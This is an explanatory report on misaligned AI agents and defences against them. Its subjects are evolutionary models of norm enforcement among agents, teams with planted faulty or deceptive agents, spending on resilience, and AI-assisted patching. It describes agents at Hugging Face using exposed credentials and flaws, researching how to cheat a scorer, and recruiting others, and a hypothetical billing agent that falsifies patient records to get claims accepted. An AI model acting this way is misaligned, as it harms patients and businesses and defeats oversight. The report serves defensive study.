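The more beer the enforcers give to humans, the easier they are to overthrow. To win directly, the invaders must make up more than about 44% of the population if the enforcers give away 20% of their beer, more than one third if they give away half, and more than about 17% if they give away 80%.

A smaller number of invaders can also take over by chance. Chassang considers a population of fixed size in which principles keep mutating, but rarely. With ten farms and s at one half, a single selfish farm among nine norm enforcers has about a 2.6% chance of eventually spreading its principles to the whole population. A single norm enforcer among nine selfish farms has only about a 0.005% chance, because it has nobody it is willing to trade with and also gives away half of what it makes. A takeover by the selfish farm is 512 times as likely as one by the norm enforcer.

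If mutations are equally likely in both directions, the share of norm enforcers in the long run is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

where N is the number of farms. For the ten farms this comes to 1/513, or about 0.2%. Larger populations make it smaller still. A norm that defeats every small invasion can therefore almost disappear in the end, because a selfish population is so much harder to leave than an aligned one.

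However, in the same model, a single selfish farm among 99 norm enforcers has roughly a four in a billion billion chance of taking over. With that many farms and very rare mutations, alignment could outlast any period that people care about. The danger comes mainly from changes that are frequent or affect many agents at once. Chassang also thinks that assuming equal mutation rates is too optimistic, since there are many ways to weaken a principle and few ways to recover the exact one that was lost.

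His remedy is the pragmatic norm enforcer. In the theoretical model, these farms behave like selfish farms while they are in a minority. They exclude others only when they make up at least half the population, and share only when they are a larger majority, which must be at least two thirds when s is one half. As a result, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. If mutations are rare and equally likely, a population of any size spends at least half its time in a state where every farm is a pragmatic norm enforcer.

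However, humans get nothing from these farms in bad times, which is presumably when they need help most. An outsider would also struggle to tell a pragmatic enforcer in a minority from a selfish farm, since both keep all their beer. A developer would take a considerable risk by training an agent to suspend its duties to people until enough other agents honoured theirs.

### The farms in simulation

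Chassang also ran the game with real AI agents. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 10 runs for each set of starting principles. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. In each run, every farm began with the same short constitution, which required it to avoid rotten seeds and, in most cases, to return at least half its beer to humans. The enforcers' constitutions added rules about whom to trade with.

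The model revised each farm's constitution after every round, adding useful lessons about seeds. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one principle using only the latest round's events. A constitution could hold at most ten principles, so lessons about seeds left less room for duties to humans. Forty of the 100 farms changed owners each round.

The table shows averages across the ten runs. Beer amounts are totals for all 100 rounds, and the alignment share is the proportion of that beer that went to humans.

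| Starting principles | Alignment share | Beer for humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Alignment declined in all four treatments, and in the first three it averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds. Few farms became openly selfish. More often, their commitments to humans became conditional, weakened, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Many farms kept refusing trades until the end, even though excluding others had lost its original purpose.

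Norm enforcers kept a higher share of beer for humans than ordinary enforcers, but humans received almost the same amount from both. The norm enforcers turned down so many trades that they had less beer to share. The extra rule would therefore do little for people who depend on the output, and in a real economy it would also delay and cancel orders for customers who had done nothing wrong.

Pragmatic enforcers did better on both measures. The simulated version was less extreme than the theoretical one. It returned half its beer when the trading partner had committed to sharing and 30% otherwise, and it relaxed its trading rules when farms had given humans less than 40% of all beer in the previous round. Chassang changed several things at once, so the results do not show whether the flexible trading rules caused the improvement or whether the 30% minimum lasted better than a demand for half.

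Ten runs with an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, gave a similar order, from 16.9% for altruists to 34.4% for pragmatic enforcers. Chassang also ran GPT-5-mini once with each of two methods for choosing which principle to rewrite. Pragmatic enforcers had the highest alignment share in both runs, but norm enforcers had a higher share than ordinary enforcers in only one.

These simulations are better evidence of which principles outlast others than of how fast real agents would drift. Chassang set high rates of death and mutation so that the farms would evolve quickly and the runs would cost less. Operators are unlikely to let a model replace one rule in a quarter of their agents each round, although agents that keep their own notes from task to task do something similar but milder.

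### Whether agents can read and refuse each other

The farms can discipline each other only because each one sees its partner's principles before it trades. This is a strong assumption. Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for Claude, but as Chassang notes, it is harder to check that an agent applies such a document to every important decision. Checking might also require companies to reveal trade secrets.

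Deception would do more damage than drift. Suppose a farm displayed the norm enforcers' principles but kept all its beer. Every enforcer would trade with it, and if the enforcers gave away half their beer, it could invest twice as much as they did. Such farms would then outgrow the enforcers even if they started out very rare, so the enforcers would no longer be protected against small invasions. The merchant has the same problem, because the furniture maker's agent could present a sensible set of principles and still open the customer records.

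Chassang suggests that agents could judge one another by their past conduct, which is more realistic. Identifiers and shared records would help here, because they would make it harder for a deceiver to leave its history behind. But a record reveals a deceiver only after it has cheated somebody, and only if somebody noticed. An agent could also behave well in many small deals and then cheat in a large one.

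The other main assumption is that production remains decentralised. A barley farm needs hops, so the hops farms have power over it. If one company grew both, no refusal to trade could affect it. Chassang accepts that his approach cannot work where production is heavily concentrated and integrated. He thinks it could still work if a few companies supplied most of the models, as long as many separate agents used them. But those agents might not act separately, since they might share the same flaws.

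Refusing to deal with an agent also fails when the agent does not need consent. The agents at Hugging Face used exposed credentials and software flaws to take what they were looking for, and nobody had agreed to deal with them. Norm enforcement is therefore better suited to misconduct in trade, such as cheating on an order, than to intrusion. The merchant would still need access controls on its records to prevent intrusion.

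### Teams with a planted faulty agent

An agent often has to work with others whose principles it cannot read. Several studies have examined this by planting unreliable agents in a team, so the researchers know how many there are but the other agents do not.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three ways of organising a team of agents. The researchers put mistakes into some agents' work and tested six systems on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two arrangements. The researchers also let agents challenge one another's work and added an inspector to review and correct messages. These measures recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

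This is encouraging about mistakes, especially because an inspector is easy to add. It is weaker evidence about misaligned agents, which might choose errors that an inspector would overlook. A hierarchy that is good at catching wrong answers may also miss ethical problems with the task itself. In the consultancy experiments by Shen and colleagues described earlier, ethical concerns got lost when a manager divided up the work.

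*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates faulty agents, which follow the rules but give wrong answers, from adversarial ones, and assumes that reliable agents cannot tell them apart. If agents punished everyone who misled them, they would also punish honest agents that had made mistakes.

Classical solutions to the puzzle work only if fewer than one third of the participants are faulty. With three generals and one traitor, a loyal general may hear conflicting stories from the other two and cannot tell which of them is lying. Adding a fourth, loyal general lets the loyal generals settle the conflict by majority. This one-third limit is unrelated to the one third in the farming game, which came from assuming that farms give away half their beer.

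*Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (2026) applied the classical limit to robots. Four AI models each planned the robots' work, and the researchers gave one model a hostile instruction to add an unwanted photograph of the object the robots were handling. In one example, this put the plan's tasks out of order. Tolerating one faulty participant requires at least four models, so a second faulty model would have exceeded the limit.

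The classical guarantees probably do not carry over to AI agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), these guarantees assume predictable participants and a fixed, known number of faulty ones. But two honest AI agents may answer the same question differently, so disagreement does not reliably indicate a fault. The number of compromised agents can also grow while the system is running.

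*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) planted a controlled share of faulty agents in groups that had to agree on a value. To succeed, a group had to choose a value that an honest agent had proposed at the start. Groups that failed usually reached no decision, rather than choosing a bad value. For a plywood order, indecision is the less harmful failure, because the furniture maker can place the order by hand. Indecision would be much worse for agents that had to agree on how to contain an attack.

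The same paper cites a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues of a system that combines answers from several models, in which a single deceptive agent cancelled all the benefit of using a team. This result is hard to compare with the 5.5% loss in the hierarchy, because the tasks differ and one study used deception while the other used planted mistakes. Together, they suggest that the number of bad agents is a poor measure of the danger unless we also know what those agents do and which other agents rely on their output.

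### How ideas spread among agents

An agent can increase the number of misaligned agents without reproducing, by persuading others. Chassang's game leaves this out, because principles spread in it only when a farm expands. He acknowledges that the reports on Hugging Face contain no sign of agents making full copies of themselves. Ideas spread instead, and he compares them to memes, the word Richard Dawkins coined for pieces of culture that copy themselves from mind to mind much as genes pass between generations.

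According to the investigators' account, which Chassang quotes, a second agent with the same task found the message board about ten hours after the first agent started it. The first agent passed on its research into cheating and its mistaken belief about how the scorer worked. The second agent accepted both, decided to delegate, and then organised hundreds of others.

Ideas can spread much faster than farms can expand in the farming game, and they can reach agents that had exactly the same training as those that refuse to join an attack. More than half of the agents on the message board eventually joined the attack. The one-third limit comes from a game about trading beer, so it does not apply to the message board, but a safeguard that assumed a small, constant minority of bad agents would have failed there within days.

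Peer pressure can also lead agents to misbehave. Norm enforcement relies on agents adjusting to what the majority does, and some of the agents in July treated others' participation as a reason to continue. Agents trained to follow a group's norms may follow bad ones just as readily. It might be safer to train them to treat a peer's refusal as a sign that an action is forbidden, but never to treat a peer's participation as a sign that it is allowed.

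### Lessons from bacteria and insurgents

Chassang looks to older fields for ways to manage populations that adapt. Bacteria can pass each other small rings of DNA called plasmids, sometimes across species, and plasmids often carry antibiotic resistance. Unrelated agents can similarly pass each other text, files and code.

Chassang argues that weak safeguards teach agents how to get around them, much as a dose of antibiotic too weak to kill bacteria can favour the resistant ones. He adds that what one agent learns can reach others through the files it leaves behind. A laboratory that runs risky tests with poor security therefore harms everyone else, even if nobody is hurt at the time. He recommends early detection and says responders should find and remove whatever a misaligned agent created. OpenAI's experience on 19 July supports that advice, since new agents regained access with material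 that earlier ones had stored.

He takes two further ideas from medicine. Biologists need approval and secure facilities for dangerous experiments on microbes, and tests that push agents to overcome safeguards could face similar oversight, with stricter requirements for more dangerous capabilities. Doctors also hold some antibiotics in reserve to keep them effective. Developers could likewise reserve some of their best models for monitoring and intervention, so that other agents could not adapt to them. But nobody would know how well a reserve model worked against those agents until it was needed.

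For agents that can plan, unlike bacteria, Chassang draws on research on insurgencies. Insurgents depend on hiding among a much larger population, so what that population tells the authorities can matter more than what soldiers see. Nearby agents can similarly observe exchanges that a central monitor cannot, so Chassang proposes training them to recognise misconduct, keep the evidence and report it clearly to humans or other agents.

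None of the agents in July 2026 reported the attack to a human. Civilians inform on insurgents more readily when the authorities protect them and provide services they value. Agents have no obvious interest in such benefits, so training would have to give them a motive to report. Training agents to report may still be easier to get right than training them to enforce norms, because a mistaken report wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while wrongly refusing to deal with another agent may leave a business without supplies it needs, such as plywood for a furniture maker.

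## Societal resilience: avoiding, withstanding and repairing harm

Some misaligned agents will get past identity checks, monitors and sanctions. The damage they do then depends partly on whether the people and organisations they reach have prepared. Bernardi and colleagues call such preparation "adaptation", which they define as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers create or how widely those capabilities spread.

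### Three places to break the chain

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability reaches users, and someone uses it in a way that could do harm. The use causes an initial harm, which has a wider impact. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails, breaks into an arms manufacturer's computers and sells what he finds to a foreign state. The break-in is the initial harm, and the impact is the lives lost if that state copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses.

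Safety training and limits on who can use a model act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use less likely. The manufacturer could make its employees' contact details harder to find.
- **Defence** makes the initial harm less likely once the harmful use has begun. The manufacturer could train employees to recognise deceptive emails.
- **Remedy** reduces the impact after the initial harm. The manufacturer could keep some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer would not know which ones to trust.

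Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the harm, because the threat of it deters people beforehand. Penalties may not deter a misaligned agent, so avoidance has to work mainly by denying the agent the access it needs to cause harm.

The framework is also an imperfect fit for misaligned agents because the line between improving a model and adapting to it is less clear than the chain suggests. One of Bernardi and colleagues' examples is a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions because AI seems more efficient. The defences they list include making sure that AI systems act as people wish even where nobody can supervise them effectively, which amounts to aligning the model.

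### A billing agent in a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital gives a contractor's AI agent access to its patient records to prepare insurance claims. The contractor tells the agent to get every claim accepted by the end of the month. The insurer rejects claims that conflict with a patient's record, so the agent starts editing the records. One claim mistakenly lists penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, so the agent deletes the allergy from the patient's record. Over three weeks, it changes 600 entries in similar ways. The initial harm is the false record, and the impact may come months later, when a doctor prescribes the patient penicillin.

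The hospital could have avoided this by letting outside agents read records but not edit them. The agent would then have had to pass rejected claims to a person. But employees would have to enter genuine corrections themselves, losing some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The restriction also wouldn't protect against an agent that gets in with an employee's login, or against the hospital's own agents, some of which need to edit records to be useful.

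The hospital could hold any change to an allergy or a dose until a pharmacist confirms it. If agents propose 300 such changes a day and each takes two minutes to check, pharmacists would spend ten hours a day checking them. Other entries, such as diagnoses and the dates of operations, would still be unprotected. Pharmacists may also start approving changes by reflex.

Repairing the records from a backup is hard. If the hospital keeps copies for only two weeks, every copy already contains some of the agent's edits. An older copy would lack everything that doctors and nurses have written since. If they make 5,000 entries a day, going back three weeks would delete 105,000 genuine entries to remove 600 false ones. The hospital therefore also needs a log of who changed what, so that it can reverse only the agent's edits. An agent identifier in each log entry would make those edits much easier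 to find.

Rehearsing a restoration is probably a larger burden than storing backups and logs, because engineers have to practise restoring a copy while the wards work on paper. A hospital that has never tried this does not know whether it would take two hours or two days. Even a perfect restoration cannot undo treatment that doctors have already given based on a false record, or restore privacy if the agent has copied the records elsewhere.

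Read-only access is the most worthwhile safeguard for this agent, because preparing a claim should never require editing a medical record. It would not help with an agent that writes up consultations. The hospital would have to rely on checks and backups for that agent, and accept that some errors will reach patients.

### Measures that help whatever the cause

A hospital would need backups of its records even without AI agents. Backups help after a fire, a failed software update or a ransomware attack, and the hospital does not have to predict what will go wrong. Bernardi and colleagues give the similar examples of backup power for hospitals and rehearsals for restarting an electricity grid.

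Other measures work only against a threat that somebody has already described. For example, hospitals could share a list of agents that have tampered with records and block every agent on it. This is quick and cheap, but it doesn't stop agents that aren't on the list yet.

| Measure | Fire or failed update | Human intruder | Misaligned agent of a known kind | Misaligned agent that does something new |
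|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backups and a change log | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps once someone notices |
| Read-only access for outside agents | No effect | Helps if the intruder hijacks such an agent | Helps | Helps unless the agent finds another way in |
| Pharmacist confirms changes to allergies and doses | No effect | Helps with those entries | Helps with those entries | Helps with those entries |
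| Shared list of agents to block | No effect | No effect | Helps | No effect |

Biosecurity has the same division. A vaccine against one virus is useless if the next outbreak involves another, while masks and cleaner indoor air reduce the spread of many. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba favours "pathogen-agnostic" measures because AI might help people create a wide range of biological threats. Zaremba now runs the resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

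Many general measures take effect late and depend on someone noticing the harm. Unlike a ransomware attack or a fire, an agent that quietly changes 600 entries may go unnoticed until the last clean backup has expired. The hospital should therefore keep backups for at least as long as an intrusion could go undetected, which might be months. The US government heard about the agent on the Medicare portal after 84 days, and a hospital with a similar delay would need backups going back at least that far.

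### How long defenders have to prepare

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. People assess the risks, choose responses, then put them in place and measure how well they work, which leads back to the first step. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to repeat this cycle effectively.

The hospital would begin by listing the agents that can reach its records and working out how each could do harm. Developers' test results and reports of incidents at other hospitals would help with this. The hospital would then compare possible measures by cost and how much useful work they would interrupt. After introducing one, it would check the effect, for instance by planting false entries in a test copy of the records and timing how long employees took to find and reverse them.

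Societies often get stuck at the last step. Even when experts agree on a response, other people may not know about it, the institutions responsible may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became common knowledge. They expect societies to have much less time to respond to AI.

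In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when the most advanced models gain a capability and when almost anyone can get it. During this period, defenders know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer eventually runs out because any given level of capability gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

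Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. If that holds for a dangerous capability, defenders have about four months before people can download a model with that capability and run it without the developer's supervision. Running it may still take expensive hardware at first. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare for misuse by a well-funded criminal group than for misuse by someone with only a laptop.

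Four months is short for an institution that sets its budget once a year. It is also an average, so a particular capability may spread faster or slower. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Defenders also lose time if they are slow to recognise what a model can do. If testers take two months to establish that a new model can break into hospital systems, defenders will have only half of the buffer left when they start work.

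Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of models with dangerous capabilities. She supports a temporary delay but not a permanent ban, which would have to cover ever smaller developers as costs fell, making it more intrusive and less effective. Researchers can also forecast capabilities earlier. When OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, Toner took this as the start of the buffer for that capability. She wanted work on defences to begin then, before any model could provide such help.

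Her argument concerns misuse, and she is much less confident that adaptation will help against AI systems that act on their own. One reason to share her doubt is that a misaligned agent has a new capability as soon as its developer does, while a criminal has to wait until it becomes available. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so Hugging Face had no buffer in which to adapt. Outsiders can count on a buffer only against agents that run on open-weight models. Those agents are the hardest to trace or switch off, so the buffer is worth using to prepare.

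### Measuring whether a society is prepared

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Researchers need a way to measure resilience before they can say more about a particular country. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the best-developed proposal, and it adapts methods that governments and researchers already use to assess how well communities would cope with natural disasters.

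Their framework measures three things:

- **Vulnerability** covers the background conditions that make harm more likely, such as how much a country relies on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers what is available right after a shock, such as emergency services and teams that respond to cyberattacks.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term policies, such as training more security specialists or setting standards for critical infrastructure.

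None of these can be measured directly, so Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators for each. Some are close to what matters, such as how quickly organisations install software fixes. Others are fairly loosely related to it, such as counting a country's GitHub users to estimate its number of cybersecurity professionals. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, but most programmers are not security specialists, and a hospital can't call on them in an emergency.

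Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia but did not attempt an overall score. Their main difficulty was that nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can place Australia above its neighbours even when all of them are badly prepared. They found a useful index for health emergencies but no cybersecurity index with the detail they needed. They still suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, screen purchases of chemical and biological materials, and get government bodies to follow good cybersecurity practice more consistently.

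The trial version covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. It has no category for misaligned agents, although several of the cyber indicators would apply to them. It also records the situation at a single moment, and a four-month adaptation buffer could open and close between two annual assessments.

A more basic problem is that most of the indicators count resources and plans. A hospital with a written recovery plan, a backup contract and a full security team would score well even if its backups did not work. Results from rehearsals would be better evidence. A health ministry could ask every hospital to restore a week of records from a copy and report how long it took and how many entries were missing. The ministry could then compare results between hospitals and from year to year. Institutions may prefer to report plans because test results could embarrass them.

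### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment is probably the largest sum that anyone has publicly attached to AI resilience, but only part of it is for resilience. According to the Foundation, the money covers two programmes, one for AI resilience and one for life sciences and curing diseases. The Foundation has not announced how it will divide the total between them, and Zaremba gives the timetable only as "the years ahead".

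The resilience programme also covers more than hospitals. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, written by the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, in March 2026, listed the programme's initial areas as biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children. By June Zaremba had added cybersecurity, with a focus on important organisations that cannot afford to protect themselves, which presumably include many hospitals. But the work on model safety includes alignment research, so some of the money will go to improving models. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team saw alignment as the main task, and that he and his colleagues now consider it "only one part of the puzzle".

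Spending on resilience has been far smaller so far. Taylor expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, which also include jobs and community projects. In June Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half of one per cent of the $25 billion. That figure covers planned grants rather than money that recipients such as hospitals or laboratories had received.

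Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2025 went to resilience. Its tax filing shows about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that $40.5 million of this went to 208 community organisations under a separate scheme.

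Spending has since increased. In December 2026 TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. These totals cover every programme, so they do not show how much went to resilience work. A slow start is not necessarily a bad sign, since a new foundation that gave away billions in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. But it would be a mistake to count the promised $25 billion as protection that already exists.

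### Passing the cost to the public

Resilience can make the rest of society pay for risks that AI companies create, as Narayanan and Kapoor admitted about downstream defences. For example, the contractor and the developer earn money from the billing agent, while the hospital pays pharmacists to check the agent's edits. If the hospital is publicly funded, taxpayers cover this cost, which isn't included in the agent's price.

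Bernardi and colleagues offer a partial answer. Without adaptation, the main way to prevent harm is to restrict what AI systems can do or who can use them, which also harms the public. A model that refuses to discuss virology might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists working on diseases. A society that can withstand more misuse can allow more good uses. The public as a whole may therefore gain from paying for resilience, but the costs may still fall on the wrong people. For example, the patients and taxpayers who fund a small hospital may pay a lot and gain very little.

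Who should pay for each precaution depends partly on why it is needed. The hospital would need backups because of fires and criminals even if agents did not exist, so it is reasonable for the hospital to pay for most of them. It needs the pharmacists' extra ten hours a day only because agents edit its records. It could charge the contractor for that time as a condition of access, which would give the contractor a reason to choose an agent that proposes fewer doubtful changes. The hospital cannot set such a condition for an agent that breaks in, so recovering the costs of a break-in depends on liability law.

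Zaremba compares AI resilience to the measures that made fire and electricity safer. Fire departments are mostly publicly funded, whereas customers pay for insulated wires and circuit breakers as part of an electrical installation. AI companies could similarly pay for some protections and include the cost in their prices. The agents that need the most protection would then be the most expensive to use.

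For now, much of what the companies contribute is voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI is offering defenders subsidised access to its AI, and a security official who works with hospitals welcomed the help. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) puts philanthropic pledges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk at almost $300 billion, but says that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have not published detailed plans for their funds. Gifts on this scale could pay for many backups. But donors can choose which risks to fund and can stop at any time, and a hospital has no claim on the money if an agent damages its records.

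The OpenAI Foundation's ties to the company add to this problem. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation's governance has alarmed nonprofit leaders and watchdogs. Nearly all of the $167 billion the foundation held at the end of 2025 was OpenAI equity and rights to more of it. A serious incident involving OpenAI's agents could therefore reduce the foundation's assets when hospitals and other victims needed the money.

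## Using AI for defence, and giving defenders access first

Backups limit the damage after an agent breaks into a system. Defensive deployment means using capable AI systems to prevent break-ins, mostly by finding and fixing software flaws. Defenders have to do this before attackers find the flaws, so AI companies have started giving selected defenders their most capable models first.

### Where the idea comes from

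In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that societies should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying harmful ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. For example, a vaccine is worth much more if it exists before anyone can make the virus.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to AI companies in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He wrote that if cautious developers move too fast, they may cause a catastrophe themselves, and if they move too slowly, someone less careful may cause one. He hoped that cautious developers could together "contain" less careful ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. He thought cautious developers should keep building powerful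 AI because they would probably need it for this. That conclusion suits AI companies' interests, but it may still be right.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a third version, "d/acc", in 2023. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", according to Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*. In January 2025 Buterin added two restraints, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025): legal responsibility for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause", built into hardware, that could cut available computing power by 90–99%.

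Karnofsky's plan depends on a few careful developers having the strongest systems, while Buterin wants protective technology to be widely available. Companies that restrict a model to chosen defenders are closer to Karnofsky's plan, and the same disagreement about how widely to share comes up whenever they decide who gets access.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

Suppose the timber merchant's website uses a free program to read the order files that customers upload, and a mistake in the program lets any visitor open the merchant's customer records. Someone first has to find the mistake, perhaps by having an AI model read the code. A second person confirms it by reproducing it on a test copy. The program's maintainer then writes a repair, or patch, and checks that it does not break anything else. The maintainer publishes a new version, but the records remain open until the merchant's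 web contractor installs it, however quickly the earlier steps went.

An attacker has less to do than a defender. He needs to find the flaw and write a working attack, and it doesn't matter to him if the attack crashes half the sites he tries it on. He can skip the search by waiting for the patch and comparing the old version with the new one to see where the flaw was. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, which are flaws that are already public but still unpatched on some devices.

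Defenders have advantages too. They can scan a program before they release it, when no attacker has a copy, and one patch can protect every site that runs the program. The offence-defence balance in software therefore depends on how well AI finds flaws, which helps both sides, and on how much it speeds up the later steps, most of which only defenders have to take.

A small calculation shows how much those steps matter. Let d be the share of serious flaws that defenders find before attackers do, and c the share of affected systems that repairs reach in time. Counting one opening for each flaw on each system, the share of openings that remain is

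exposure = 1 − d × c

| Situation | d | c | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.60 | 46% |
| A better scanner | 0.99 | 0.60 | 40.6% |
| Faster repair and installation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19% |
| A better scanner that overloads maintainers | 0.99 | 0.50 | 50.5% |

Making the scanner nearly perfect reduces exposure by only 5.4 percentage points, while getting repairs to nine systems in ten reduces it by 27. Even a scanner that found every flaw first would leave 40% of the openings, because four systems in ten would still get the repairs too late.

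The last row covers the case where the two shares affect each other. If the volume of new reports slows maintainers so much that c falls below about 54.5%, the better scanner leaves everyone more exposed than before. Attackers can also lower c by working faster. A merchant who installs updates every two weeks is safe while attackers need a month to turn a patch into an attack, but is exposed once they need only a few days.

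The invented figures weight all flaws equally, but an intruder needs only one. If the merchant's site has five flaws and chance alone decides which get fixed, the chance that all five are fixed is about 5% at the starting point and 35% with faster repairs. In practice, though, owners who install one update late tend to install them all late. The formula also leaves out stolen passwords, which patches can't fix and which helped the agents get into Hugging Face.

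### How well AI finds and repairs flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the early steps under controlled conditions in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026) describes the teams' systems, which used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what there was to find.

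In the AIxCC final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped to run the contest. DARPA reports this as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The final's percentages fit a total of 63 planted flaws, but the slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* count 70, which lowers the results to 77% and 61%. Because these are combined results, a defender who bought one system should expect less.

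The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and each successful task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws, all for Java programs and none for C. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes for work on important real software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

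The contest covered writing patches, but organisations also have to install them. A health official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Even if a patch takes 45 minutes to write instead of a week, the average hospital is still exposed for well over a year.

### What defenders found with Mythos, and what they repaired

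Anthropic ran the largest trial outside a contest. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. Most of the partners build or maintain software that many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

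Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free to use and often maintained by volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A project cannot distribute a patch before someone writes it, so c for these flaws could not yet be higher than 14%. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on an overstretched system. Several maintainers had told it they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

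Companies did better with their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could assign paid staff to the work and did not have to persuade anyone else.

Larger figures published in October show that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that defenders had released over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 flaws. This ratio is rough because a single patch can close several flaws and the figures come from a survey with 33 responses. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also reports that organisations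 sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher, which would make the backlog longer if correct.

The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the firm, which sells information about software flaws. It draws on Anthropic's public record of its findings in open-source software. On 2 November, the record listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

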